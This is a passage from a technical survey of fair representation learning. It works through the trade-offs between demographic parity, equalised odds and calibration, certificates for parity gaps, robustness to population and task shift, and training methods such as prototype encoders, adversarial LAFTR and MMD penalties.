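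The first and third rules are equally accurate in both groups, but their errors affect different people. The first rule's only mistakes are refusing people in group 0 who would have repaid and lending to people in group 1 who will default. The third rule gives repayers the same chance of a loan in both groups.

The parity gaps of 20 and 16 points follow from a general formula. A group's approval rate is π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. Under equalised odds only π differs between the groups, so subtracting one approval rate from the other gives

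parity gap = |π₀ − π₁| × |TPR − FPR|

The gap therefore grows as the predictor gets better at telling repayers from defaulters, up to the full difference in base rates.

The same subtraction, applied to any set of codes, shows how much a representation with Z ⟂ A | Y can still reveal about the group. The total variation distance between the groups' codes equals |π₀ − π₁| times the distance between the codes of repayers and those of defaulters. In this example the distance between the groups' codes is at most 0.20, so a probe's balanced accuracy is at most 60%. If the representation also predicts repayment perfectly, the best probe reaches exactly 60%. Parikh and colleagues conclude that some encoding of the attribute is necessary when the attribute correlates with the outcome. If an auditor's probe reached a balanced accuracy of 75%, the codes would contain information about the group that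 the base rates cannot explain.

### What parity costs in errors

When base rates differ, any predictor that satisfies parity must make mistakes, and it is easy to calculate the minimum. Write q for a group's approval rate and e for its error rate, the share of its members for whom Ŷ ≠ Y. If a bank made no mistakes, q would equal π. Each loan to a defaulter raises the number of approvals by one, and each refusal of a repayer lowers it by one. The difference between q and π therefore cannot exceed the share of mistakes:

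|q − π| ≤ e

Now go from one base rate to the other by way of the two approval rates. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance is no longer than the detour:

|π₀ − π₁| ≤ |π₀ − q₀| + |q₀ − q₁| + |q₁ − π₁| ≤ e₀ + Δ + e₁

where Δ is the parity gap. Rearranging gives

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| − Δ

Parikh and colleagues credit the version for exact parity partly to McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*. The proof above follows *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, which also gives the version with a parity gap. (None of the 2,040 evaluations by Parikh and colleagues falls below the bound. None could, because the inequality holds for the rates counted in any dataset.)

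In the 60–40 example, the two groups' error rates under exact parity must sum to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more. Approving the best 50% of each group achieves the minimum sum.

The inequality does not mention Z. It holds for a model trained on the raw data, for a set of thresholds chosen by hand, and for a loan officer who has never heard of representations, provided the approval rates match. *Inherent Tradeoffs* makes this point by letting the encoder be the identity map, which leaves the data unchanged. The cost therefore comes from requiring parity of the predictions. Representation independence inherits it because it forces every predictor to satisfy parity. For a representation that is only approximately independent, the parity gap cannot exceed the total variation distance between the groups' codes, so

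e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| − total variation distance

The closer the producer brings the distance to zero, the higher the minimum error for everyone who uses the codes to predict Y.

The minimum can be substantial for real data. In the Adult census data, 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000, so under exact parity the error rates for men and women must sum to at least 20 percentage points. McNamara and colleagues (2017) also used records of offences in Broward County, Florida. The recorded rates of reoffending within two years were 59% for African Americans and 44% for everyone else, which gives a minimum of 15 percentage points.

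However, this is a minimum for the total error, and doesn't show how much error parity adds. The neural network that *Inherent Tradeoffs* trained on Adult without a fairness constraint already had error rates that summed to 27.5 points. The inequality doesn't rule out a model that satisfies parity with the same total error. If the total error without parity would be below the minimum, the inequality implies that parity must add error.

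The minimum also does not determine which group bears the errors. Suppose that group 0 makes up 90% of applicants in the 60–40 example. A bank that wants the highest overall accuracy under parity would approve 60% of each group. It would make no mistakes in group 0 and lend to 20 defaulters per 100 applicants in group 1. Its overall error rate would be 2%, so overall accuracy would barely reflect the 20% error rate in group 1.

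Equalised odds has no such minimum, since a perfect predictor satisfies it, but it can still reduce accuracy when the data are imperfect. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, adapt a geometric argument from Hardt and colleagues. For each group, they plot the region of false and true positive rates that classifiers can achieve with the available data. A rule with equal error rates must lie in both regions, so the group that is harder to predict limits the accuracy for the other. Suppose a bank can approve 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in group 0, but its best rule for group 1 approves 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters. To equalise the rates, it must use the worse pair in both groups, which raises the error rate in group 0 from 10% to 30%. Better data about group 1 would reduce this loss of accuracy but would not lower the minimum under parity.

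### Criteria that exclude each other

The formula for the parity gap also shows when parity and equalised odds can both hold. The product |π₀ − π₁| × |TPR − FPR| is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR = FPR. In the second case, repayers and defaulters have the same chance of a loan, so the bank's decisions distinguish between them no better than a random draw would.

In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) give an example with 8,000 mortgage applicants, in which 2,000 of the 6,000 experienced workers and 200 of the 2,000 young workers repay on time. A preselection that satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds picks 30% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in each group. It finds 600 of the experienced repayers and 60 of the young ones, the same numbers that drawing 30% of applicants at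 random would produce on average. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on parity. They note that parity is widely used in legal frameworks because it requires no record of the true outcome.

The same holds for the representation. If there are two outcomes and the groups have different base rates, a producer who wants both Z ⟂ A and Z ⟂ A | Y must give repayers and defaulters the same distribution of codes, which makes the codes useless for predicting repayment.

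With three or more outcomes, the two criteria can both hold for a useful code. Suppose borrowers default, repay late or repay on time, in shares of 30%, 40% and 30% in group 0 and 40%, 20% and 40% in group 1. An encoder gives the code "high" to 10% of defaulters, 30% of late payers and 50% of punctual payers, regardless of group, so Z ⟂ A | Y holds. Z ⟂ A also holds, because 30% of each group receives "high": group 1's larger shares of defaulters and punctual payers offset its smaller share of late payers. Parikh and colleagues state that unequal base rates make the criteria incompatible for several classes as well, but this example shows that their claim is too general. Such a balance would be a coincidence in real data.

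Calibration within groups leads to further conflicts, which became prominent through COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. As Reich and Vijaykumar recount, the news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS wrongly classified Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Other researchers then found that its scores were calibrated for both groups.

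When base rates differ, representation independence rules out calibration in both groups, however good the model's data are. If a score is calibrated within a group, its average over the group equals the base rate, which in the example is 0.6 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1. But any score computed from an independent representation has the same distribution in both groups, and therefore the same average.

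Outcome-conditional representation independence excludes calibration for a different reason. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person with code z will repay are

[π / (1 − π)] × [P(z | Y = 1) / P(z | Y = 0)]

Under Z ⟂ A | Y, the second factor is the same in both groups, while the first is 1.5 in group 0 and 0.67 in group 1. If 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters are coded "high", the second factor for that code is 9, and 93% of people coded "high" repay in group 0, compared with 86% in group 1. Among people coded "low", 14% repay in group 0 and 7% in group 1. As with the earlier two-code encoder, no single score per code is right for both groups. A user who knew each applicant's group could correct the scores, but they would then depend on A as well as Z, and equalised odds would no longer be guaranteed.

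A perfect predictor avoids this second conflict because it gives every repayer a score of 1 and every defaulter a score of 0. Parikh and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every combination of group, score and outcome has positive probability. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is enough to assume that the prediction is imperfect.

### Conflicts that disappear for decisions

The conflicts with calibration arise when a single output has to meet both criteria. Reich and Vijaykumar show that a calibrated score can still produce decisions with equal error rates, at a cutoff that is the same for both groups. Their construction starts with the decisions. In the example with rates of 90% and 10%, they would give each person a score equal to the share of repayers among people with the same decision and the same group:

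| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for approved applicants | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Score for refused applicants | 0.14 | 0.07 |

These scores are calibrated within each group by construction. A lender that applies a cutoff of 0.5 to everyone reproduces the original decisions, which satisfy equalised odds.

The method works only if all the approved scores are at or above the lender's cutoff c and all the refused ones are below it. For rates that are equal in both groups, Reich and Vijaykumar turn this into two conditions:

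TPR / FPR ≥ c / [β × (1 − c)], where β = π / (1 − π) in the group with the lower base rate

(1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR) > β × (1 − c) / c, where β = π / (1 − π) in the group with the higher base rate

At a cutoff of 0.5, the left-hand side of each condition is 9 and the right-hand side is 1.5, so both conditions hold. A more cautious lender with a cutoff of 0.9 needs a TPR / FPR of at least 13.5. It would refuse everybody in group 1, because their highest score is 0.86, and equalised odds would fail. More informative data would allow higher ratios.

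Reich and Vijaykumar report that their method can eliminate the differences in error rates in COMPAS while keeping its scores calibrated. In their lending application, the method raised the lender's profit and gave creditworthy applicants in every group better access to loans, compared with the common practice of leaving out sensitive features.

In the table, scores of 0.93 and 0.14 occur only in group 0, and scores of 0.86 and 0.07 only in group 1, so a probe would identify everyone's group correctly. If the lender passed these scores on as a representation, the total variation distance between the groups would be 1, the maximum, even though the lender's own decisions have an odds gap of zero. The method therefore suits a producer who knows which cutoff the lender will use and can accept a guarantee that covers only that decision.

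Parity is compatible with calibration in the same way. Suppose half of group 0 has a score of 0.9 and half 0.3, while half of group 1 has 0.7 and half 0.1. The average scores match the base rates of 60% and 40%, so the scores can be calibrated. A cutoff of 0.5 approves half of each group.

The next table lists the conflicts that Parikh and colleagues derive for representations, with the assumptions stated for a yes-or-no outcome. Each conflict also requires base rates to differ between groups. The last column gives the result when parity or equalised odds applies only to the decision at one cutoff.

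| Requirement on Z | Conflicts with | Further assumption | For a decision at one cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z ⟂ A | Equalised odds | The score depends on Y | Conflict remains, unless TPR = FPR |
| Z ⟂ A | Calibration within groups | None | Conflict can disappear |
| Z ⟂ A ∣ Y | Demographic parity | The score depends on Y | Conflict remains, unless TPR = FPR |
| Z ⟂ A ∣ Y | Calibration within groups | Prediction is imperfect | Conflict can disappear |

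Approved applicants still repay at different rates in the two groups, 93% in group 0 and 86% in group 1. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that equal error rates force such differences in predictive values when base rates differ. A lender who reads "approved" as a statement about risk will therefore find that it indicates a different level of risk in each group.

### Differences within an outcome class

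The criterion Z ⟂ A | Y treats everyone with the same outcome as comparable. Parikh and colleagues object that people with the same outcome can differ in ways that matter, such as the severity of a disease, and that the distribution of those differences can vary between groups.

Suppose each group has 100 patients with the disease, and 30 in group 0 and 70 in group 1 have a severe form. A code that marks severe cases "urgent" and mild ones "routine" would violate Z ⟂ A | Y by 40 percentage points. To satisfy the criterion, a producer could mark 50 patients in each group "urgent", which would add 20 mild cases in group 0 and leave 20 severe cases in group 1 marked "routine". "Urgent" would then mean a severe case for 60% of the patients marked that way in group 0 and for all of them in group 1, and a doctor who saw only the code would not know which rate applied. The encoder would also have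 to treat patients with the same symptoms differently depending on their group. Alternatively, the producer could give every sick patient the same code, which would not mislead anyone but would remove severity from the data.

A requirement on the predictions alone is less damaging. A hospital could keep severity in Z and train a predictor that reports only whether a patient has the disease. If the predictor recognises mild and severe cases equally well, it can satisfy equalised odds without losing anything.

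But severe cases are often easier to recognise. Suppose a test detects 95% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones in both groups. Its true positive rate is then 77.5% in group 0 and 87.5% in group 1. The test violates equalised odds by 10 points even though it detects cases of the same severity equally well in both groups, so part of the objection also applies to the criterion for predictions.

The natural remedy is to divide the outcome more finely, into healthy, mildly ill and severely ill, and to require independence within each of the three classes. The representation may then contain severity, and a difference in severity between the groups no longer counts as a violation. This requires training data with recorded severity, and it splits each group into smaller classes, which makes the distributions harder to estimate. It also does not help with disease subtypes that nobody has identified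 yet.

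## Guarantees when the task, user or population changes

The guarantees so far compare two groups within one population, and those for equalised odds also concern a single outcome. But after a producer releases an encoder, another user with a different purpose may use it to predict a different outcome in a population the producer never sampled.

### Three kinds of user

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues classify users by their aims in *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021). Their malicious and accuracy-driven users correspond to the adversarial and indifferent vendors of Madras and colleagues. A representation protects against a malicious user only if every classifier built on it is fair. It protects against an accuracy-driven user if every classifier with the lowest possible error is fair. A fairness-driven user looks for a rule that is both fair and reasonably accurate,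 so only one such rule has to exist.

More information always gives a malicious user more ways to discriminate and a fairness-driven user more ways to be fair. For an accuracy-driven user, Lechner and colleagues prove that the same feature can widen the gap between groups when the producer adds it to one set of features and narrow it when the producer adds it to another. The producer therefore can't vet features one at a time. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 20% of repayers in each group. Adding rent payment records for group 0 alone corrects the mistakes in that group, and the gap in true positive rates grows from 0 to 20 points. If the lender had made these mistakes only in group 0, the same records would have closed a 20-point gap.

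Some criteria cannot hold against malicious users when base rates differ between groups. One requires approved applicants to repay equally often in both groups. Any user can violate it by approving everybody, because the approved applicants then repay at their groups' base rates.

### A different population

Suppose an encoder has two codes, 1 and 0, and in one year it gives 1 to half of each group. The code Z is then independent of the group A, so every rule that uses only Z satisfies parity. The next year, the same encoder gives 1 to 50% of group 0 and 70% of group 1. A bank that still approves everyone with a 1 now has a parity gap of 20 points.

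Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful representation can guarantee parity in every population. Any representation with more than one code allows a rule that approves some possible applicants and refuses others. Such a rule must approve some people in one group and refuse some in the other. In a population made up of only those people, it approves all of one group and none of the other. Lechner and colleagues prove a similar result for equalised odds, in which each person's true outcome stays fixed and only the mix of people changes.

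These proofs allow the population to change in any way, but a weaker guarantee holds if the change is limited. If the distribution of codes moves by a total variation distance of s₀ in group 0 and s₁ in group 1, the triangle inequality implies that the worst parity gap grows by at most s₀ + s₁. In the example, s₀ is 0 and s₁ is 0.20, and the gap grows by exactly 20 points. To use this bound, the producer must know roughly how far the distributions will move.

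Many papers report learning fair representations. Lechner and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict their theorems, because the positive results assume that the designer has access to the population in which fairness will be judged. They consider this assumption justified only in very limited situations, since loan applicants, for example, differ between lenders, branches, loan sizes and dates. A credit bureau that rechecks its representations on current applicants every few months can satisfy the assumption for parity, but someone who publishes a dataset once cannot.

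One of their illustrations is misleading, however. Parity compares shares within each group, so a change in the groups' relative size does not break it. They imagine a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants, and treat the changed ratio as the obstacle to parity. The guarantee fails if the 37 applicants differ from the 20,000 in ways that the code records. Small numbers also produce gaps by chance. If every applicant at this branch has an even chance of approval, the difference between the two approval rates has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

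### When only the base rates change

The outcome-conditional criterion can survive one common kind of change. Parikh and colleagues consider a population in which the groups' base rates change but the features of repayers and of defaulters in each group keep the same distribution. They prove that Z ⟂ A | Y then continues to hold, while Z ⟂ A generally does not. The reason is visible in the formula for the share of a group whose codes lie in a set S:

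P(Z ∈ S | A = a) = πₐ × P(Z ∈ S | Y = 1, A = a) + (1 − πₐ) × P(Z ∈ S | Y = 0, A = a)

The two probabilities on the right-hand side do not change if the encoder is fixed. The conditional criterion compares only those probabilities between groups, so it is unaffected. The marginal criterion compares the left-hand side, which is an average weighted by the base rates.

The earlier encoder, which marks the best half of each group when the base rates are 60% in group 0 and 40% in group 1, could produce the change from 50% to 70%. In group 1, it marks every repayer and one in six defaulters. If that group's base rate rises to 64%, the encoder marks 64 repayers and 6 defaulters per 100 applicants, or 70%. It still marks 50% of group 0. Parity fails even if both base rates become 60%, because the encoder then marks 67% of group 1. An encoder that marks 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in both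 groups has an odds gap of zero at any base rates.

Parikh and colleagues trained encoders on data with equal base rates, then evaluated them on versions of that data with up to 75% of one group's positive examples removed.

| Criterion in training | Gap measured | Equal base rates | Largest difference in base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z ⟂ A | Parity gap | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Z ⟂ A ∣ Y | Odds gap | 0.05 | 0.03 |
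| Z ⟂ A ∣ Y | Parity gap | 0.01 | 0.32 |

The conditional encoder kept its odds gap small but lost more parity than the marginal encoder, so it cannot replace the marginal encoder for a producer who wants parity.

The experiment changed only the number of positive examples, which satisfies the theorem's assumption by design, but real changes may not satisfy it. Parikh and colleagues suggest that a disease could become more common in one group because doctors adopt diagnostic criteria that fit the group better. But new criteria would also change who counts as sick, perhaps by adding milder cases, so the features of sick patients would change too. Similarly, in a recession, people who look like reliable borrowers may default. The producer would then have to check the conditional criterion again using new outcomes, which a lender learns only after the loans have run for some time.

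### What a sample can certify

Even if the population stays the same, the producer sees only a sample of it. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (Gitiaux and Rangwala) proves that the worst parity gap can be estimated from a sample, without assumptions about the population, if and only if the chi-squared mutual information between the features X and the code Z is finite for every distribution of the features. This quantity measures how much detail about a person the code retains.

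For an encoder that uses no randomness and has k codes in use, the quantity works out at k − 1, so the condition is that the number of codes is finite. The size of the number also matters. Write I for the chi-squared information and n for the number of people in the sample. For any method of auditing, there is a population in which the average error of the estimated gap is at least

(1 − 1/I)ⁿ

With 1,001 codes, this minimum is 0.37 for a sample of 1,000 people and negligible for 10,000. The difficulty comes from codes that the sample misses, since each might belong entirely to one group. An encoder that gives every person a different code is the extreme case.

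Gitiaux and Rangwala also show that ordinary mutual information is not an adequate replacement. They construct an encoder with infinitely many codes for which the mutual information between X and Z is finite, but Z determines the group and no finite sample is enough to detect this.

Their remedy for continuous codes is to add random Gaussian noise, which makes different people's codes overlap. If B is the greatest length of a code before the noise and σ is the noise's standard deviation, the average error is at most

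2 × exp(B² / 2σ²) × (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people sampled from each group. With 10,000 people from each, the limit is 0.07 if B equals σ and 0.30 if B is twice σ. If B is three times σ, the limit is 3.6, which rules nothing out. A useful theoretical guarantee therefore needs noise on roughly the same scale as the code. Gitiaux and Rangwala found no strong evidence that this significantly worsened the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in their experiments.

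*FARE* objects that this kind of result limits the average error over the samples a producer might have drawn, but gives no assurance about the sample the producer actually has. Its own method uses a restricted encoder, one with a fixed, finite set of codes. The encoder is a decision tree that gives everyone in the same leaf the same code. In one tree with six leaves, people over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science share a code. While building the tree, the method rewards splits that separate outcomes and penalises splits that separate groups.

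The producer then computes a certificate in three steps. First, it uses the training data to put limits on each group's share of the population. Second, it counts the members of each group at every leaf, using people whose data was not used to build the tree, and calculates the largest imbalance that is plausible given the counts. Third, it averages these imbalances over the leaves, using another set of people to estimate how common each leaf is and adding a margin for error in that estimate. The probabilities of error in the three steps add up to 5%, so the resulting limit on the parity gap holds with 95% confidence for every classifier a user might train.

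The certificate is loose when leaves contain few people. If a leaf has 50 people from each group, a 95% confidence interval for group 0's share runs from about 40% to 60%. With 500 from each group it runs from 47% to 53%. In runs tuned for accuracy, raising the maximum number of leaves from 3 to 50 increased accuracy from 78.6% to 81.2% and reduced the measured parity gap from 0.081 to 0.058. But the certificate rose from 0.138 to 0.303.

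*FARE* tests its certificate on health records, with age as the sensitive attribute. A neural network trained on one representation had a parity gap of 26.2%, and the certificate was 39.1%. The researchers trained 24 other classifiers on the same codes, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had larger gaps than the original network, but all stayed below the certificate. When representations were tested on outcomes the encoder was not trained for, the certificates were often much looser, at 48% to 73% for classifiers with measured gaps of at most 20%.

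A *FARE* producer finds out how strong the guarantee is only after building the encoder. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FRG, which lets the producer choose the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level in advance. FRG uses most of the training data to find an encoder that is likely to pass a final check, and trains an adversary to recover A from its codes. For the check, it uses held-out data to compute an upper confidence limit on the adversary's parity gap. If the limit is below the largest acceptable gap, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". It does not try another encoder on the same held-out data, because repeated attempts would eventually produce a pass by luck.

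Luo, Wang and colleagues ran FRG on 20 random training samples from each of three datasets, at a confidence level of 90%. The gap stayed within the threshold in at least 90% of runs, and FRG returned an encoder in at least 90%. Most of the six earlier methods in the comparison exceeded the threshold more often. FARE usually stayed within it, but the bounds it certified were often several times larger than the threshold.

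A FARE certificate covers every possible function of the codes because it counts people at every leaf, whereas FRG's guarantee assumes an optimal adversary, which FRG approximates with a trained model. In the earlier example with two coin flips, a linear adversary would find no gap, so FRG would release an encoder that reveals everyone's group. The 90% confidence level accounts for chance in the held-out data but not for a weak adversary.

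These certificates all assume that future people come from the same population as the sample. Luo, Wang and colleagues leave changes in the features or the sensitive attribute to future work, but say that FRG can handle "label shift" because parity does not depend on outcomes. This is true if the outcomes change while the features stay the same, but not for the change in base rates above, which altered the features in group 1 and created a 20-point gap. A producer who suspects such a change can compute a new FARE certificate from a fresh sample of X and A, without waiting for outcomes.

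### A second task

A new task causes a different problem, even if the people stay the same. Suppose a bank and an insurer use the same codes, the bank to predict who will repay and the insurer to predict who will make a claim. Lechner and colleagues prove that no representation can allow perfect predictions of both outcomes and guarantee equalised odds for both even when users are malicious, unless each outcome has equal base rates across groups. The other exceptions are trivial cases in which the two outcomes are identical or, in a case the theorem omits, exact opposites such as repayment and default.

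The proof uses each outcome as a prediction of the other. If the codes allow perfect prediction of claims, a malicious bank could use "will claim" as its rule for deciding on loans. That rule must therefore satisfy equalised odds for repayment, which means that the claim rate among repayers is the same in both groups, as is the claim rate among defaulters. By the same argument, "will repay" must satisfy equalised odds for claims.

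These conditions conflict unless the base rates are equal. Suppose that 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 repay, and that 20% of repayers and 50% of defaulters claim in each group. Out of 100 people in each group, 12 repayers and 20 defaulters claim in group 0, and 8 repayers and 30 defaulters claim in group 1. Repayers therefore make up 38% of claimants in group 0 and 21% in group 1, so an insurer that selected people by whether they will repay would violate equalised odds.

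The theorem concerns perfect prediction, and Lechner and colleagues leave approximate accuracy and fairness to later work. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, give a partial answer. They describe a representation by α, the total variation distance between the groups' codes, and β, one minus the distance between the codes of people with positive and negative outcomes. When β = 0, Z predicts Y perfectly. They prove that the parity gap, the odds gap and their measures of miscalibration are all at most a constant times the larger of α and β, even if the producer did not know the task. The constant depends on the base rates and group sizes.

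To see why accuracy helps, consider the simplest case, where both groups have the base rate π and Z predicts repayment perfectly, so repayers and defaulters never share a code. The distance between the groups' codes is then π times that distance among repayers plus 1 − π times that distance among defaulters. The gap in true positive rates therefore cannot exceed α / π. With α = 0.05, the limit is 10 percentage points if half of each group repays. If the positive outcome has a base rate of 5%, the limit is 100 points, which every classifier satisfies.

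This is consistent with the theorem of Lechner and colleagues, which exempts the case of equal base rates. By the earlier bound on errors, α and β can both be zero only in that case. For groups of equal size with base rates of 60% and 40%, α + β must be at least 0.20. Shen and colleagues also state that their results apply only when the population does not change.

The weakness of their guarantee is that β depends on the task, which the producer does not know. Shen and colleagues reply that if a representation predicts an outcome poorly, nobody is likely to deploy the predictions. But moderately accurate predictions can still be very unfair. The lender in the previous section who satisfied parity under equal base rates classified 75% of applicants correctly, yet had an odds gap of 60 points.

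The limits that Shen and colleagues computed also vary greatly in usefulness. On the Adult census data, where men and women have different base rates, the guaranteed limit on the gap in true positive rates was 1.0, the largest possible value, while the measured gap was 0.038. On photographs of objects, they predicted the background colour and treated the object's colour, which was independent of it, as the sensitive attribute. The balanced accuracy was 96%, the limit was 0.106 and the measured gap was 0.004. Because they estimated α with a trained probe, these limits hold only if the probe was strong enough.

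### When removal can improve accuracy

A parity guarantee is safest when the population stays the same. But in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) argue that removing the attribute can improve accuracy only when the population changes. They consider tasks such as medical diagnosis, where the goal is to predict as well as possible for every group and equal approval rates have no value in themselves.

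They divide the input into task features, which the disease causes, and group features, which the sensitive attribute causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion and the pigmentation of the surrounding skin. They call data biased if group features help to predict the label even when the task features are known. This can happen because the disease looks different in the two groups, because it is more common in one, or because doctors label the groups differently.

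Jones and colleagues define removal as effective if it eliminates information about the group that an ordinary model would have retained in training. Removal is harmless if the representation keeps everything in the input that helps to predict the outcome in deployment. They then prove that it cannot be both when the training and deployment data have the same distribution:

- An ordinary model retains group features only if they help it to predict. Effective removal therefore requires biased training data.
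- An independent representation uses only task features. It loses nothing in deployment only if group features would not have helped there, so harmless removal requires unbiased deployment data.
- The same distribution cannot be both biased and unbiased.

The first step describes an ideal model with unlimited data, but Parikh and colleagues report that every ordinary model in their experiments encoded the group more strongly than accurate prediction required, and removing the excess need not do harm. The second step also excludes encoders that use group features to correct the task features. Suppose a blood marker is 10 units higher in group 1, among both sick and healthy people, and the disease is equally common in both groups. An encoder that subtracts 10 units in group 1 can produce a code that is independent of the group and predicts the disease as well as the original data. If an ordinary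 model had kept the marker and the group separately, removing the group information this way would be effective and harmless. The theorem is therefore a good description of methods that discard group features, but not of all methods that achieve independence.

Jones and colleagues tested the argument with 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images, covering 11 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. When the training and test data had the same distribution, removing information about the sensitive attribute from the representation left accuracy about the same or reduced it for both groups in all 11 combinations.

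Jones and colleagues biased one group's training data by corrupting its images, dropping some of its examples or altering its labels, and tested the models on unaltered data. Removing information about group membership raised that group's accuracy only when the images had been corrupted and a classifier could easily identify the group from an image. It gave little benefit for the other two kinds of bias. When the groups were hard to tell apart, it substantially reduced accuracy for both. Jones and colleagues suggest that information about the group may then be entangled with signs of the disease, so removing one also damages the other.

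Removal is most promising when training images contain an obvious difference between groups that will be absent in deployment. For example, a hospital might have taken most of its X-rays of one group with a faulty scanner that it has since replaced. It is hard to confirm that a real case fits this description, because the hospital would need unbiased data to test the model. As Jones and colleagues point out, a hospital with such data could train on them directly, without removing anything.

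## Training methods for each kind of criterion

Neural networks are trained by gradient descent, in which a program changes the model's weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. Independence from the sensitive attribute is hard to use as a loss because it is a property of whole distributions, and the producer has only a sample. A small change in the weights also usually leaves every yes-or-no decision unchanged, so the gradient of the decisions' parity gap is usually zero and doesn't indicate how to change the weights. Training methods therefore replace the criterion with a smoother quantity, but training can sometimes reduce that quantity without producing a model that meets the criterion.

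Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, write the usual objective as a weighted sum:

(1 − γ) × prediction loss + γ × fairness loss

The prediction loss keeps the code useful, and the methods differ mainly in the fairness loss.

### Prototypes

The encoder that Zemel and colleagues introduced in 2013 stores a fixed number of prototypes, imaginary people described by the same features as real ones. It assigns a person x to prototype k with probability

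M(x, k) = exp(−d(x, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ))

where vₖ holds the prototype's features and d is a squared distance with a weight for each feature. Nearer prototypes are more likely. Each prototype also has a number wₖ between 0 and 1, its predicted chance of a positive outcome. Training adjusts the prototypes and both sets of weights to reduce a weighted sum of three terms:

- The fairness loss takes the average of M(x, k) in each group and adds up the absolute differences over all prototypes.
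- The reconstruction loss compares each person's features with the average of the prototypes, weighted by M(x, k).
- The prediction loss compares the outcome Y with the prediction Σₖ M(x, k) × wₖ.

Only the prediction loss uses Y. The basic encoder doesn't need A at decision time, but an extended version does, because it has separate feature weights for each group. Zemel and colleagues included these weights to handle cases where, say, economics grades predict success at university in one community and sporting excellence predicts it in another.

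The target is representation independence, Z ⟂ A. A fairness loss of zero achieves this if the data user receives a single prototype, drawn at random with these probabilities. If the user receives the probabilities themselves, zero loss guarantees only that their averages match between the groups. For example, suppose there are two prototypes. Everyone in group 0 has a probability of 0.5 for the first, while half of group 1 has 0.9 and half has 0.1. The fairness loss is zero, but a user who approves everyone whose probability for the first prototype is above 0.6 approves nobody in group 0 and half of group 1. Zemel and colleagues prove that the groups' average predictions are equal at zero loss, and they note that this depends on the predictions being linear in the probabilities.

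### An adversary that receives the code

Madras and colleagues called their 2018 method LAFTR, after the title of their paper. It trains four networks together. An encoder produces Z, a classifier predicts Y from Z, a decoder reconstructs X from Z and A, and an adversary h guesses A from Z. The combined loss is

L = α × L_C + β × L_Dec + γ × L_Adv

where L_C is the classifier's error, L_Dec is the decoder's error and L_Adv is the adversary's success. For representation independence,

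L_Adv = 1 − (average of |h − A| in group 0) − (average of |h − A| in group 1)

This is the score from the earlier bound on the parity gap, except that the adversary outputs a number between 0 and 1 instead of exactly 0 or 1, so that small changes in the weights affect the score. If it outputs 0.3 for everyone, its average errors in the two groups are 0.3 and 0.7, and it scores 0.

Training alternates between two steps on small batches of people:

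1. With the adversary fixed, the encoder, classifier and decoder change to reduce L.
2. With those three fixed, the adversary changes to increase L.

After training, the producer keeps only the encoder. The decoder receives A so that the code does not have to contain it. Madras and colleagues used the decoder when the codes were meant for new tasks, but not when they served one known task. Without the decoder, the adversary would lead the encoder to discard everything irrelevant to the original label.

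To target Z ⟂ A | Y, the producer uses the earlier score for an adversary that also sees Y, with one average for each combination of group and outcome:

L_Adv = 2 − (sum of the four averages of |h − A|)

When the adversary is also given the true outcome Y, the fairness loss no longer penalises a code that reveals the group only through the outcome. Suppose the code is the true outcome, and 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 repay. An adversary without Y can score 0.20 by guessing group 0 for repayers and group 1 for defaulters. An adversary with Y scores 0, because everyone with the same outcome has the same code. For equal opportunity, the producer includes the averages for only one outcome in the fairness loss.

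This version needs Y for everyone in the training data, even if the producer drops the classifier. The encoder never receives Y, so it can process new applicants. If it also receives A, as it did in the experiments by Madras and colleagues, the producer must know A at decision time.

A score near zero shows only that the current adversary fails to predict the sensitive attribute. The encoder was trained against that adversary, so this is even weaker evidence than the failure of an ordinary probe, and a newly trained probe is a better test.

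### Matching distributions without an adversary

A producer can avoid the alternating steps by computing a distance between the groups' codes directly. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, used an encoder that receives X and A and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, from which it draws the code at random. One term of the loss pulls these distributions towards the same standard normal distribution for everybody. This discourages dependence on A but doesn't eliminate it, particularly if Y and A are correlated. They therefore added a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy:

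average similarity within group 0 + average similarity within group 1 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

The similarity of two codes is exp(−c × squared distance), where the designer chooses c. If both groups have the same distribution of codes, two people from different groups are on average as similar as two from the same group, and the penalty is zero. With this measure of similarity, a penalty of zero also implies that the distributions are the same, but only in the limit of an infinite sample. Louizos and colleagues saved time by approximating the penalty with 500 random features instead of comparing every pair of people.

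The penalty targets Z ⟂ A and doesn't use the outcome Y. But Louizos and colleagues found that training without outcomes could make Z unrelated to Y when Y and A are correlated, so they trained with outcomes and had the model fill in any that were missing.

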